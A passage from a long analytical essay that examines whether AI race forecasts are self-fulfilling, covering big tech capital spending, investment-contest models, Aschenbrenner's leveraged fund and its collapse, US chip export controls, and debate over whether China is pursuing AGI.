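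The conclusion depends on the figure of 1,000, which nobody can check. If an executive believes that falling behind would cost 4,000, the tipping point falls to 1/21. A forecast that the winner will take nearly everything can therefore justify building even when demand looks very unlikely, much as General Groves could justify his program with a small chance of a German bomb.

Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, calls the companies' situation a strategic trap and treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every large company does best to invest heavily because overinvesting costs only money while falling behind threatens its survival. A company in that position would build regardless of what it heard about a rival's budget. In the worked example, by contrast, a company with q below 1/6 holds back, but news that raises q can lead it to build.

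### How one budget can raise another

Suppose a company puts q at 10 percent. Building would lose 180 on average and waiting only 100, so it waits. Then a rival announces a huge data center. The company thinks there was an 80 percent chance the rival would do this if it had good evidence of coming demand, and a 30 percent chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the announcement raises q to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.27), or about 23 percent. Building now loses 154 on average and waiting loses 229, so the company builds too.

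If a third company that also starts at 10 percent sees both projects and treats them as independent evidence, its estimate rises to 44 percent. But the second company had no information of its own and was only reacting to the first, so the two projects together justify no more than 23 percent. Economists call this an information cascade. The first announcement may itself have been weak evidence, because a chief executive who is certain that superintelligence is near will build whether or not customers are coming.

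A rival's spending can also increase the loss from falling behind. If more capacity would let the rival take more customers, that loss might be 2,000 instead of 1,000, and the tipping point would drop from 1/6 to 1/11. More often, a rival's spending discourages investment. A shipping company that hears a competitor has ordered ten ships will normally expect lower freight rates and may cancel its own order. Companies raise their budgets in response to each other's spending only if they learn about demand from one another or think a few winners will take most of the market.

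A company that builds to order doesn't have to guess in this way. Once customers have signed contracts for the capacity, q is already close to 1, so a rival's announcement can hardly raise it. Spending to fill orders should therefore change with orders, while competitive spending should also change when a rival makes an announcement.

### Orders or rivals?

The companies have plenty of orders. In October 2025 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company expected to be short of capacity until at least the middle of 2026. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion in contracted future revenue. When it lowered its 2026 spending guidance by $5 billion in October, it attributed the cut to outside suppliers delivering capacity late, not to weak demand. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reports strong cloud growth at Alphabet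 and Microsoft. Amazon expects its cloud business to be able to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

The executives' language is also consistent with ordinary customer demand driving the spending. Fitzgerald counted mentions of superintelligence on each company's earnings call and found none for Amazon or Alphabet in October. Executives have reason to stress customers when they talk to shareholders, but they would presumably have mentioned a race to superintelligence if they thought it would reassure investors.

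However, many of the orders come from companies in the race. OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion in orders. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on OpenAI's commitment to use two gigawatts of Amazon's chips and Anthropic's commitment to use five. If OpenAI orders more computing power because it fears Google, and Microsoft builds to fill the order, that fear increases Microsoft's spending even though Microsoft is only serving a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic also need computing power for their own paying users, and the contracts do not separate the two purposes.

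Some evidence suggests that companies change their plans after a rival's announcement, but it is mostly that one announcement came soon after another. Three days after the Stargate announcement, Zuckerberg said Meta would spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, more than analysts expected. Meta had already told investors the previous October that spending would grow significantly, so he may have made the decision before Stargate was announced.

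Alphabet raised its 2026 spending guidance on July 22, 2026. According to 李 (2026), in *继谷歌财报引发抛售潮后，亚马逊、Meta与微软本周将面临投资者的审慎评估* for the Chinese site IT168, Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, wrote that this made Amazon and Microsoft more likely to do the same. About a week later, Amazon raised its guidance to $220 billion from the $200 billion it had maintained since February. But earlier in July, several analysts had already predicted an increase because of Amazon's custom chips, its satellite internet business and the rising price of memory chips. Alphabet's shares had also fallen 7 percent after its announcement, so investors did not seem to be rewarding companies for spending more.

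Companies also raise each other's budgets by competing for the same parts, such as memory, which drives up prices. Microsoft estimated in April that higher component prices, caused by demand for AI chips, accounted for $25 billion of its planned spending. Each company has to pay more for the same capacity, whatever it believes about the others.

Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to other businesses on a huge scale. Meta has no comparable cloud business, yet its spending has grown about fivefold since 2023, compared with roughly fourfold at Amazon and sixfold at Alphabet and Microsoft. If cloud orders explained the boom, Meta's spending should have lagged far behind. Using AI to sell advertising accounts for part of Meta's increase, but in October the company described its newest models, called Muse, as very expensive to run and not yet profitable. Its spending looks more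 like Zuckerberg's bet on timing than a response to orders.

The evidence suggests that customer demand directly explains most of the cloud companies' spending, and that belief in a race explains some of that demand and a good deal of Meta's budget. Nobody outside the companies can quantify either effect.

### Economic models of an investment race

Economists study this kind of rivalry as a contest, in which competitors spend to improve their chances of winning a prize. In the simplest version, two companies compete for a prize worth 1,000, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. A company that expects its rival to spend 40 does best by spending 160. If it expects 160, it does best by spending 240. They settle at 250 each, so together they spend half the value of the prize. With four companies, the total rises to three-quarters.

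A company will spend more as the amount it expects its rival to spend rises to 250. Above 250, it will spend less, as in the game of chicken. If it expects its rival to spend 640, it should spend only 160, because catching up is no longer worth the cost. A forecast that convinces both companies that winning is worth 2,000 doubles what each of them spends.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, builds a more realistic model. Companies compete over time for a few dominant positions, and they can borrow or buy stakes in one another to finance an early start. The model's numbers are based on company accounts and disclosed deals. The paper finds that companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, or about three times as much if lower prices do little to increase demand.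 The rush to commit early also makes a bust more likely. These estimates of waste depend on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the revenue, which the paper does not test.

*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI training with education. If each improvement in a model's ability brings a larger return than the last, companies will often invest as much as they can, and will overinvest just to stay ahead.

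*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) describes a contest that has little to do with AGI. In their account, companies use heavy spending and low prices to build AI into their business customers' operations while those relationships are forming. Switching later would cost the customers too much, even for a better product. This reason to hurry doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence, which supports the view that much of the spending would have happened anyway.

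Wachter and Wachter explain the spending without appealing to rivalry. They assume that companies invest until an extra dollar just pays for itself, and they infer from the spending what the companies must expect. To justify the spending forecast for 2027, AI would have to make its own sector about 2.7 times as productive. If further jumps of that size followed, AI could add up to 58 percentage points to American economic growth by 2030.

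Economists can read the same budgets as evidence of waste or of high expectations. The readings conflict because a company counts customers taken from a rival as a gain, although the economy as a whole gains nothing. If companies are investing 1.5 times the right amount for this reason, their spending implies a productivity gain closer to 1.8 than 2.7. This adjustment is rough because the two models define the right amount of investment differently. The size of the budgets may also be partly an effect of earlier forecasts, which makes it weaker evidence that AGI is near.

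### A forecaster who bet on his forecast

Aschenbrenner launched his investment firm, Situational Awareness LP, in 2024, and the blogger kiankyars (2026) found a founding date of September on its website. Its first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. According to a profile in Fortune (2025), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, wrote that Aschenbrenner argued the world had not come close to "pricing in" what was coming. If Aschenbrenner was right, anyone who believed his essay could profit by buying what the AI boom would need before other investors recognized that need.

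The fund bought shares in companies that make memory chips, build data centers and supply power, and it bet against software companies it expected AI to ruin. By October 2025 it held more than $1.5 billion. It later peaked at $45 billion, and in June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported a gain of 1,000 percent in two years, according to The Free Press.

Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, describes how the fund then nearly collapsed. It had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. A fund that borrows at the lower ratio and puts everything into shares loses all its own money if the shares fall by 25 percent. In July, investors began to doubt that AI spending would pay off, and several of the fund's main holdings fell by about 30 percent. Rival traders worked out what it owned and bet against those shares, expecting that it would have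 to sell. Banks demanded more collateral, and the fund sold shares to raise it, which pushed prices down further.

Aschenbrenner compared this to a bank run, and it closely resembles Merton's example. Traders who expected him to be forced to sell helped force him to sell. Similar behavior had probably helped him while his holdings were rising, as investors studied his public filings to buy what he was buying.

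The hedge fund Citadel bought most of his public holdings at more than 10 percent below their market price, and about $10 billion remained. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that his fund was up 88.5 percent for the year through September. To be up that much after losing 65 percent in the third quarter, it must have more than quintupled in the first half of the year.

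*爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, a Tencent article by 晓静 (2026), puts the fund's disclosed public holdings at $1.58 billion on September 30. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that they included more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing power, along with options on the memory maker Sandisk and the power supplier Bloom Energy. SharonAI's shares fell 58 percent in October, though the fund may have sold by then. The fund's largest private investment was Anthropic until it went public.

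Aschenbrenner kept his forecast after the losses. In a letter dated November 24, he told investors to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, as Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. He also expected the leading laboratories' combined revenue to reach an annual rate of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The fund had stopped borrowing and was not accepting new money, but he thought it might borrow again at lower levels.

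The July collapse was mainly a failure of risk management. The fund could have gone bankrupt in 2026 even if its predictions about AI in 2028 were right. Its earlier gains are equally poor evidence for superintelligence, since its shares would have risen with any boom in data centers.

### Could the fund have moved spending?

At its peak, the fund was worth about 6 percent of what the four large companies plan to spend in 2026. Those companies still pay for much of their construction with their own profits. When the fund bought existing shares, its money went to the previous owners, not the company. Buying shares can still support construction indirectly by raising the share price, which makes it easier for the company to sell new shares or borrow.

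This indirect help could matter to smaller companies. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four specialized data center companies together spent $38 billion on construction and equipment in 2025, less than the fund's peak value. A fund that buys their shares and attracts imitators could plausibly help them build sooner. The fund also invested directly in private companies, including the data center builder Fluidstack.

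The fund mostly profited from the large companies' spending and did not cause it. The collapse provides a rough test of this. If the companies' plans had depended on the fund's money or Aschenbrenner's reputation, they should have cut back after July. Their combined guidance for 2026 was $720 billion to $745 billion in July and $720 billion to $740 billion in October, and late deliveries explain the only reduction.

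The essay may have had more influence through the people it attracted. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of March 2026, Gross was helping to lead Meta's AI infrastructure team, Meta Compute, and Friedman was leading Meta's AI products. So two people who had put money behind Aschenbrenner's forecast were helping to run AI at the company whose spending is hardest to explain by customer orders. But both had invested in AI for years and may have backed him because they already agreed with him.

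### How the money could run out

A race forecast can help fulfill itself by attracting investment, but it can also fail if the building it encourages leads to a crash. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, Storm expects such a crash because he thinks adding computing power and data cannot produce AGI. So far the technology has not been the weak point. The evaluation group METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

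Even a successful technology can leave its builders with too much capacity. To avoid this, according to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), each year's AI revenue has to cover depreciation, running costs and a return on the money invested. Alphabet recently put about 65 percent of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment that last around six years, and the rest into data centers that last seven to 40. If a company invests $200 billion in that mix, its data centers last 20 years on average, and investors want a 10 percent annual return, it needs about $45 billion a year in AI revenue on top of running costs. A second year of building at the same rate adds another $45 billion to the revenue it needs each year.

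Reliance on credit is a more immediate weakness. In the year to September 2026, the four companies had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the latest quarter Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more than they took in. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes a shift from funding investment out of profits to borrowing. Oracle, one of OpenAI's main Stargate partners, made the shift early. *Mind The GAAP* (2025) reports that Oracle was borrowing $1.64 billion every working day in late 2025, when a measure of the risk on its debt reached a three-year high.

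A loss of confidence could spread because the companies finance one another. Cloud companies buy stakes in AI laboratories, which spend the money on cloud computing, so trouble at one company quickly reduces another's revenue. The BIS warned in its 2026 annual report that disappointing returns could cause "a sudden pullback in financing" and a long investment bust, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) adds that a fall in American shares could reduce wealth around the world, because those shares make up so much of the global market.

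In the October selloff, smaller data center companies lost a third or more of their value in a month, while the large companies kept their plans. A crash would therefore probably stop the most indebted builders first and leave the race to fewer, richer competitors. Even they would find it hard to stop, since Alphabet alone had promised $924 billion in future purchases by the end of September. After earlier manias, newcomers could use the railways and fiber-optic cables that bankrupt companies left behind, but many of today's chips will be out of date within a few years.

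The idea of an AI race could also give governments a reason to keep supporting AI spending. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for financing AI infrastructure, then withdrew the remark after criticism. David Sacks responded that there would be no federal bailout, because the United States had at least five leading AI companies and others would replace any that failed.

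## How China responded to American forecasts and chip controls

Americans who cite a race to justify faster spending or lighter rules usually name China as the rival. If their forecasts are self-fulfilling abroad as well as at home, China should have changed course after hearing them. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to commit to AGI later, once it saw what American companies had built. Other writers fear that American race talk and limits on chip sales could push China into the race sooner. But some of China's plans predate both the race talk and the chip limits.

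### Beijing's plan of 2017

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. American alarm came later, so it cannot have caused the plan. Transformer describes an early example, a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the consulting firm Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history".

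Leading the world in AI is a different goal from building AGI, and people still disagree about whether the plan included both. In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, presented the dispute as a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic". The Skeptic argues that Beijing's priorities at the time were narrow uses such as facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. China also announced an AI "megaproject", but spent only about $300 million on it and divided the money among dozens of small research projects.

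*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) traces China's pursuit of AGI to the same plan, citing one phrase about "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and another about AI that generalizes well. These phrases are thin evidence for a national goal, because both describe subjects for basic research and neither sets a budget or a deadline. Johnson also writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 did not yet use the Chinese term for AGI, although the first phrase he quotes contains it.

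The plan does show that China's leaders already saw AI as a contest between countries. In October 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI was a key means of gaining the initiative in global technological competition. He urged scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones of AI's frontiers".

### The chip controls of October 2022

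In October 2022 the Biden administration barred American companies from selling China the most powerful graphics chips, or the advanced machinery needed to make them, without a license. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, described the approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he points out that China could still buy many other chips for games, electronics and ordinary business.

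The administration tightened the rules several times. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, lists the main steps. In 2023 officials changed the performance thresholds to cover more chips. In 2024 they blacklisted many more Chinese companies and restricted more chipmaking tools. In January 2025 they introduced a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Framework, to stop Chinese companies from getting the restricted hardware through other countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May.

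The controls also changed the United States' goal. Sullivan said in September 2022 that in certain technologies America had to keep "as large a lead as possible". He later explained that the administration did not want to sell China chips that were only one generation behind. A government with that goal will treat any Chinese progress as a problem, even if America is making progress too.

### Was the government afraid of Chinese AGI?

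American officials mostly gave military reasons for the controls at the time. Triolo recounts that they cited China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its armed forces, and the danger that American chips would be used in supercomputers for modeling weapons. The title of the October 2022 rule includes the word "supercomputer" but not "AGI".

Sullivan gave a broader explanation in 2026. He said the administration was already convinced in 2022 that AI would "transform basically everything", and that a lead in computing power would bring a lead in AI, particularly for national security. He did not mention AGI, but he had at least considered it. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, he organized a planning exercise in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might go. The scenarios ranged from trade wars to real wars and possibly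 the arrival of AGI.

According to Triolo, the idea of using chips as a chokepoint also came partly from AI safety researchers, who saw control of computing hardware as a way to keep anyone from misusing advanced AI. He says their concern with misuse in general turned into a concern with China in 2021 and 2022.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published two days before Biden left office, makes the most sweeping claim about motives. It says that every background conversation with his senior officials came back to the subject of China. It also says that officials had privately calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch", and that this was the reason for the chip controls. The officials are anonymous, and they were looking back on four years of policy just after announcing the toughest controls of all. The phrase "the AI punch" could also refer to many things short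 of AGI.

Transformer concludes that fear of AGI was part of the motive from the start. But it also says the administration's concern about AGI grew after ChatGPT, which OpenAI released more than a month after the first rule. The fear therefore explains the later tightening better than the original decision. Without it, military rivalry would probably still have led to some controls. A national commission on AI had already recommended tighter limits on chipmaking equipment in 2021. It is harder to explain why officials singled out chips for training AI unless they expected AI to become far more important than it was then.

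### China's answer was to make its own chips

Sullivan expected China to retaliate. He says the administration kept the controls narrow partly to show Beijing that the United States could do much more, and that China responded cautiously, with limits on gallium and germanium exports that he calls manageable. When Trump announced tariffs of 145 percent in 2025, China threatened to withhold rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need, and Trump backed down. Sullivan has an obvious interest in a comparison that flatters his own policy. Still, the larger American step brought a larger Chinese response, as we would expect in a security dilemma.

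China's longer-term response was to depend less on foreign chips. This policy also predates the controls, since Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014. Without the controls, it would almost certainly have gone on subsidizing the industry, though perhaps not on the scale of the fund's third round in 2024. But the controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers, which subsidies could not easily buy. Chinese AI companies had little reason to use inferior local chips while they could get Nvidia's best ones. Once they could not, they needed Chinese chipmakers to succeed. Triolo describes how Huawei, the telecommunications company, set out to rebuild the entire chip supply chain inside China. He adds that Eric Schmidt, whose commission had recommended chip controls, came to accept that they had sped up Chinese progress.

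Sullivan thinks the controls are working. He argues that China has far less computing power than the United States and its allies, and that DeepSeek's chief executive would call this the main obstacle to his company's progress. The controls could both slow Chinese AI now and strengthen Chinese chipmaking later. Which effect matters more depends on when AGI arrives. If it comes within a few years, China's new chip industry may not be ready, but if it takes much longer, the United States will have helped create a competitor. Triolo notes that some supporters of the controls now say a clear American advantage could take a decade to appear.

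None of this amounts to a Chinese race to AGI. A country that cannot buy advanced chips has good reason to make them, whether it wants them for superintelligence, phones or missiles. Beijing has recently given up computing power for the sake of independence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, a 2026 commentary by Kyle Chan, reports that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, China limited imports of the chip to protect its own manufacturers. Those limits are consistent with planning for a much longer contest, whereas a government in a hurry to reach AGI would have bought as many of the chips as it could.

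### DeepSeek and the change of mood

DeepSeek, a lab owned and funded by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. Sullivan told PBS that the company surprised much of the world "because people thought China was much further behind". Critics of the chip controls took DeepSeek as proof that the controls had failed, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw it as a reason to keep them. He said in May 2025 that people had exaggerated the company's abilities, but that it might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power.

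DeepSeek quickly became a source of national pride in China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi within weeks. Allen Zhu, a prominent investor who had called believers in AGI delusional a year earlier, said DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI". In February the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, or about $52 billion, on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than it had invested over the previous decade.

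The government's enthusiasm was more practical. ChinaTalk's Skeptic observes that the best seats at Xi's meeting went to companies that make hardware, such as Huawei and the carmaker BYD. In the annual work report that followed Liang's meeting with Li, the government promised wide use of large AI models, along with phones and computers that run AI, but did not promise a program to build AGI. Companies soon added DeepSeek's model to products ranging from the messaging app WeChat to air conditioners.

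In April 2025 Xi led his first Politburo study session on AI since 2018 and called on his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Beijing clearly felt more confident and competitive after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek's success had prompted this change, and no available record suggests that American predictions of a race had much to do with it.

### The case that the state is not racing

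Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh set out the skeptical view in a 2026 book chapter, "The most dangerous fiction". Transformer quotes his warning that "the world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) states the logic of this view: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win."

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that Beijing instead hopes AI will make industry more productive, because China needs to replace an economic model built on cheap exports. Most of the influential policy advisers they describe see today's AI methods as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. If the government shares that view, it has little reason to stake its budget on reaching AGI quickly.

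The skeptics find the same priorities in official documents. In spring 2023 the Politburo called for developing "artificial general intelligence", as the Chinese term is usually translated. But a commentary in the party newspaper People's Daily soon explained the term more broadly, as meaning systems that do many tasks rather than one. The industry ministry then made the subject a funding priority, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse. The projects it described were data centers with 1,024 chips each, while American companies were planning clusters of 100,000.

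In August 2025 the State Council issued detailed instructions for its AI+ initiative, which aims to spread AI through industry, science, health care and government. Transformer notes that the instructions don't mention AGI or superintelligence. The March 2026 Five-Year Plan does mention general AI, but Transformer takes its cautious wording to mean that Beijing has not committed to any particular approach. The plan also makes robots and other physical uses of AI a target industry, according to Chan.

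China's AI spending also supports the skeptics. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan in AI financing over five years, or about $28 billion a year, for everything from chips to drones and new materials. Alibaba has promised about $17 billion a year, less than half of what Meta invested in 2024. Private laboratories have much less. By May 2026 Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone.

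Someone who believes China wants to race could reply that it would build huge clusters if it had the chips. The controls make this hard to test because they restricted China's ability to race, whatever its intentions. ChinaTalk's Skeptic partly answers this by noting that China added an estimated 1 million AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for ten clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among many small sites and left many underused. Beijing's later decision to limit H200 imports also suggests that a chip shortage doesn't fully explain why China hasn't built huge clusters.

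Chan thinks Chinese companies are racing, but toward other goals. They try to get more from each chip, to spread their models around the world by giving them away, and to put AI into cars, phones and robots. One technique for getting more from each chip, quantization, stores a model's numbers less precisely and can halve the memory the model needs. Another activates only part of a model for each request. By early 2026 DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power. Training on the output of American models, which Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of doing on a large scale, may explain part of this success, but Chan doesn't think it explains all of it.

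But his distinction between efficiency and AGI may not last. A laboratory that learns to do more with 10,000 chips will also do more with 100,000, so today's search for efficiency would mean that a later push for AGI needs fewer chips.

Rendall and colleagues, who share the skeptics' view of China, think policymakers will tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. By that reasoning, a visible American breakthrough would do more to convince Chinese policymakers than another American speech about one.

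### The case that it wants AGI as well as wide use

Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, thinks the party wants both to use AI everywhere and to achieve AGI, and that the skeptics are wrong to treat these as alternatives. He argues that each goal helps with the other. Wide use brings growth, revenue and political support, and advanced research keeps China from depending on foreigners for the most important technology. A factory program therefore doesn't prove that China lacks interest in AGI.

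His best evidence comes from below the national level. In 2020, researchers founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence with backing from the city government and two national ministries. Its task is to build agents with the core mental abilities of people, which is much closer to the American idea of AGI than building chatbots for factories is. In 2023, Beijing's city government adopted measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore "new paths" to general AI. Anhui province had its own three-year plan, and in April 2025 Shanghai announced a program covering several kinds of AGI research.

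The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate also cites statements by influential people. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. Liang says of DeepSeek, "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin, who runs the lab Moonshot, has called AGI the only meaningful thing to work on for the next ten years. The Believer also notes that prominent Chinese thinkers worry that AGI could threaten human survival, which would make little sense if they thought it impossible.

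Johnson is less convincing when he interprets national policy. He says the AI+ instructions make AGI a goal of national planning, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. But the passages he quotes are about scientific models, AI agents and companies built around AI, and none mentions AGI. He and Transformer hardly disagree about what the text says, but he thinks that using agents and general models throughout the economy amounts to pursuing AGI, and Transformer does not.

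Johnson also cites a September 2025 speech by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who called AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Seven months earlier, Wu had called AGI the ultimate goal. Johnson takes such statements as a sign that the state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. But Wu's company sells computing power, and bold forecasts help to sell it. American executives say similar things without speaking for the US government. Other Chinese executives are more doubtful, including Robin Li of the search company Baidu, who has said that the best current AI is far from AGI.

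Even Chinese researchers who want AGI may not be in the race Americans imagine. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world, so having the biggest computing cluster would help him little.

ChinaTalk concluded in 2025 that the Skeptic had the better case, especially about the government, and later evidence mostly supports that conclusion. The Five-Year Plan gives Johnson some support, because its wording about exploring paths to general AI resembles the language Beijing's city government used in 2023. An idea that local officials were testing is now in a national plan, though still without a budget or deadline.

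Both sides of the dispute pose a problem for the claim that American forecasts are self-fulfilling. If Johnson is right, China's pursuit of AGI began between 2017 and 2020, before most American talk of an AGI race, and the forecasts were more accurate than their critics allow. If the skeptics are right, the forecasts have not yet come true. Triolo wrote in 2025 that the race to AGI already appeared to be "a self-fulfilling prophecy", but his examples were DeepSeek's success and Huawei's work on chips. These examples support the claim that American controls intensified a contest over chips, but do not show that American talk gave Beijing a new goal.

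### A rival that plans to follow

China might also prefer to let Americans take the risks and then catch up. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggested this in November 2024, in remarks reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024). Drawing on the physicist Steve Hsu's account of a visit to China, Gwern wrote that there was no Chinese Manhattan Project and no race, and that Chinese leaders were confident they could copy any important result within a few years and then produce it more cheaply, as the carmaker BYD had done after Tesla.

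This would matter in the stag hunt from the worked example, where a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0. If it instead got 2.5 by copying the winner, holding back would be worth 4 − 1.5p and racing 3 − p, where p is the probability that the rival races, so holding back would be better at any p. A forecast that the Americans are racing would then not change the country's decision, but a forecast that the first country to reach AGI will dominate forever could, because a follower would have nothing to gain.

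Gwern thought an American race could create its own rival in this way. If the United States reached AGI first, Xi would see how badly he had misjudged the situation, and China would start a crash program to catch up within a year or two. In *Winning Arms Races*, Gwern asks supporters of a race for their "long-term exit plan". An American government with a year's lead could sabotage Chinese laboratories, sell China the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth. Gwern doubts that the supporters have chosen one of these, and unless they have, the purpose of the lead is unclear.

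Another forum user objected that Gwern had misreported Hsu and posted part of the podcast transcript. In it, Hsu said that the Chinese investors and technologists he met expected to keep up in AI and that the government had national plans for data centers and chips. He also said that American controls had pushed Chinese chip companies to work together. Hsu later clarified that government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier, including in AGI and superintelligence, although few top officials expected a sudden transformation.

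This correction weakens Gwern's claim that China had no interest in competing. His question about what follows an American victory is still open, and it is more urgent if Hsu is right, because a rival already near the frontier would need less time to catch up.

### What Chinese experts say about American race talk

Several Chinese experts say that talk of an AI race makes caution harder to defend. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes this argument most fully in *Beyond the AI Race*. Xiao writes that if AI is treated as a contest to win, speed comes first, and companies and governments share less information about dangers. Each side also starts to see the other's precautions as hostile moves, and anyone who proposes cooperation seems to be giving up an advantage.

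Xiao also warns of a danger particular to AI, that a system's accidental failure may look like an attack. A government with little trust in the other side and little time to decide could retaliate for an accident. Xiao recommends modest steps that the two countries could take while still competing, such as comparing methods for testing AI, rehearsing responses to accidents together and agreeing on how to contact each other when something goes wrong.

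Kwan Yee Ng, who works on international AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Her remark fits the complaint from Shanghai in 2025 that the American AI Action Plan had undercut Chinese advocates of safety rules. Chinese officials have also publicly rejected the idea of a race. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", and Li Qiang called for global solidarity on AI.

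Chinese officials have reasons to say this, since American officials might allow more chip sales to China if they were less alarmed. Sullivan accuses Beijing of trying to get the United States to drop the controls by promoting the idea that they are bound to fail. Xiao's and Ng's arguments do not depend on these motives, but they describe a general pressure without naming a safety rule that China abandoned because of American talk.

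China's recent conduct does not show a clear retreat from caution. In 2023 Baidu waited months for official approval to open its chatbot to the public, even though ChatGPT was already famous. In February 2025 Chinese experts launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, with government support. Rivalry also did not prevent Biden and Xi from agreeing in November 2024 that people, not AI, must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Sullivan says this statement took a year to negotiate, even though he calls it "the lowest of low hanging fruit."

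American actions may have hurt cooperation more directly than American rhetoric. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the international network of safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. These are bigger obstacles than rhetoric for a Chinese researcher who wants to compare safety tests with American colleagues.

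### How little outsiders can see

Almost everything outsiders know about China's intentions comes from what Chinese people have chosen to tell them. Xiao published in English, Ng spoke to a foreign journalist, and Hsu said he could not reveal much about his meetings. Politburo study sessions produce official summaries, not transcripts. Historians learned why Khrushchev had bluffed about missiles only after they could read Soviet leadership records, and nobody outside China has comparable records of its decisions about AI.

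Some signs suggest growing secrecy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI industry leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. This could protect a secret program, but it could equally protect ordinary commercial knowledge or keep executives from being arrested abroad. Rendall and colleagues qualify their claim that China is not acting as if it were racing with the words "at any rate in public".

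Physical evidence is harder to hide, though satellites can locate a data center much more easily than they can show what its chips are doing. ChinaTalk suggests watching for the government or major investors to start concentrating their resources while changing how they talk about AGI. Triolo says the agency most likely to be involved is the National Development and Reform Commission, which approves AI data centers and tracks the country's computing power. It could favor one or two companies without announcing a race, and foreigners might first notice when other Chinese laboratories ran short of chips.

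## The September 2026 appeal to slow down

In September 2026, several heads of American AI laboratories who had justified racing by pointing to a rival said publicly that AI development should slow down. If a race forecast can make companies race by convincing them that others will, a call for restraint from the same people might have the opposite effect. In the stag hunt, it would work by making each side think its rivals are less likely to race. Outsiders can check whether American laboratories slow down more easily than they can check what Beijing intends.

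### What Amodei asked for

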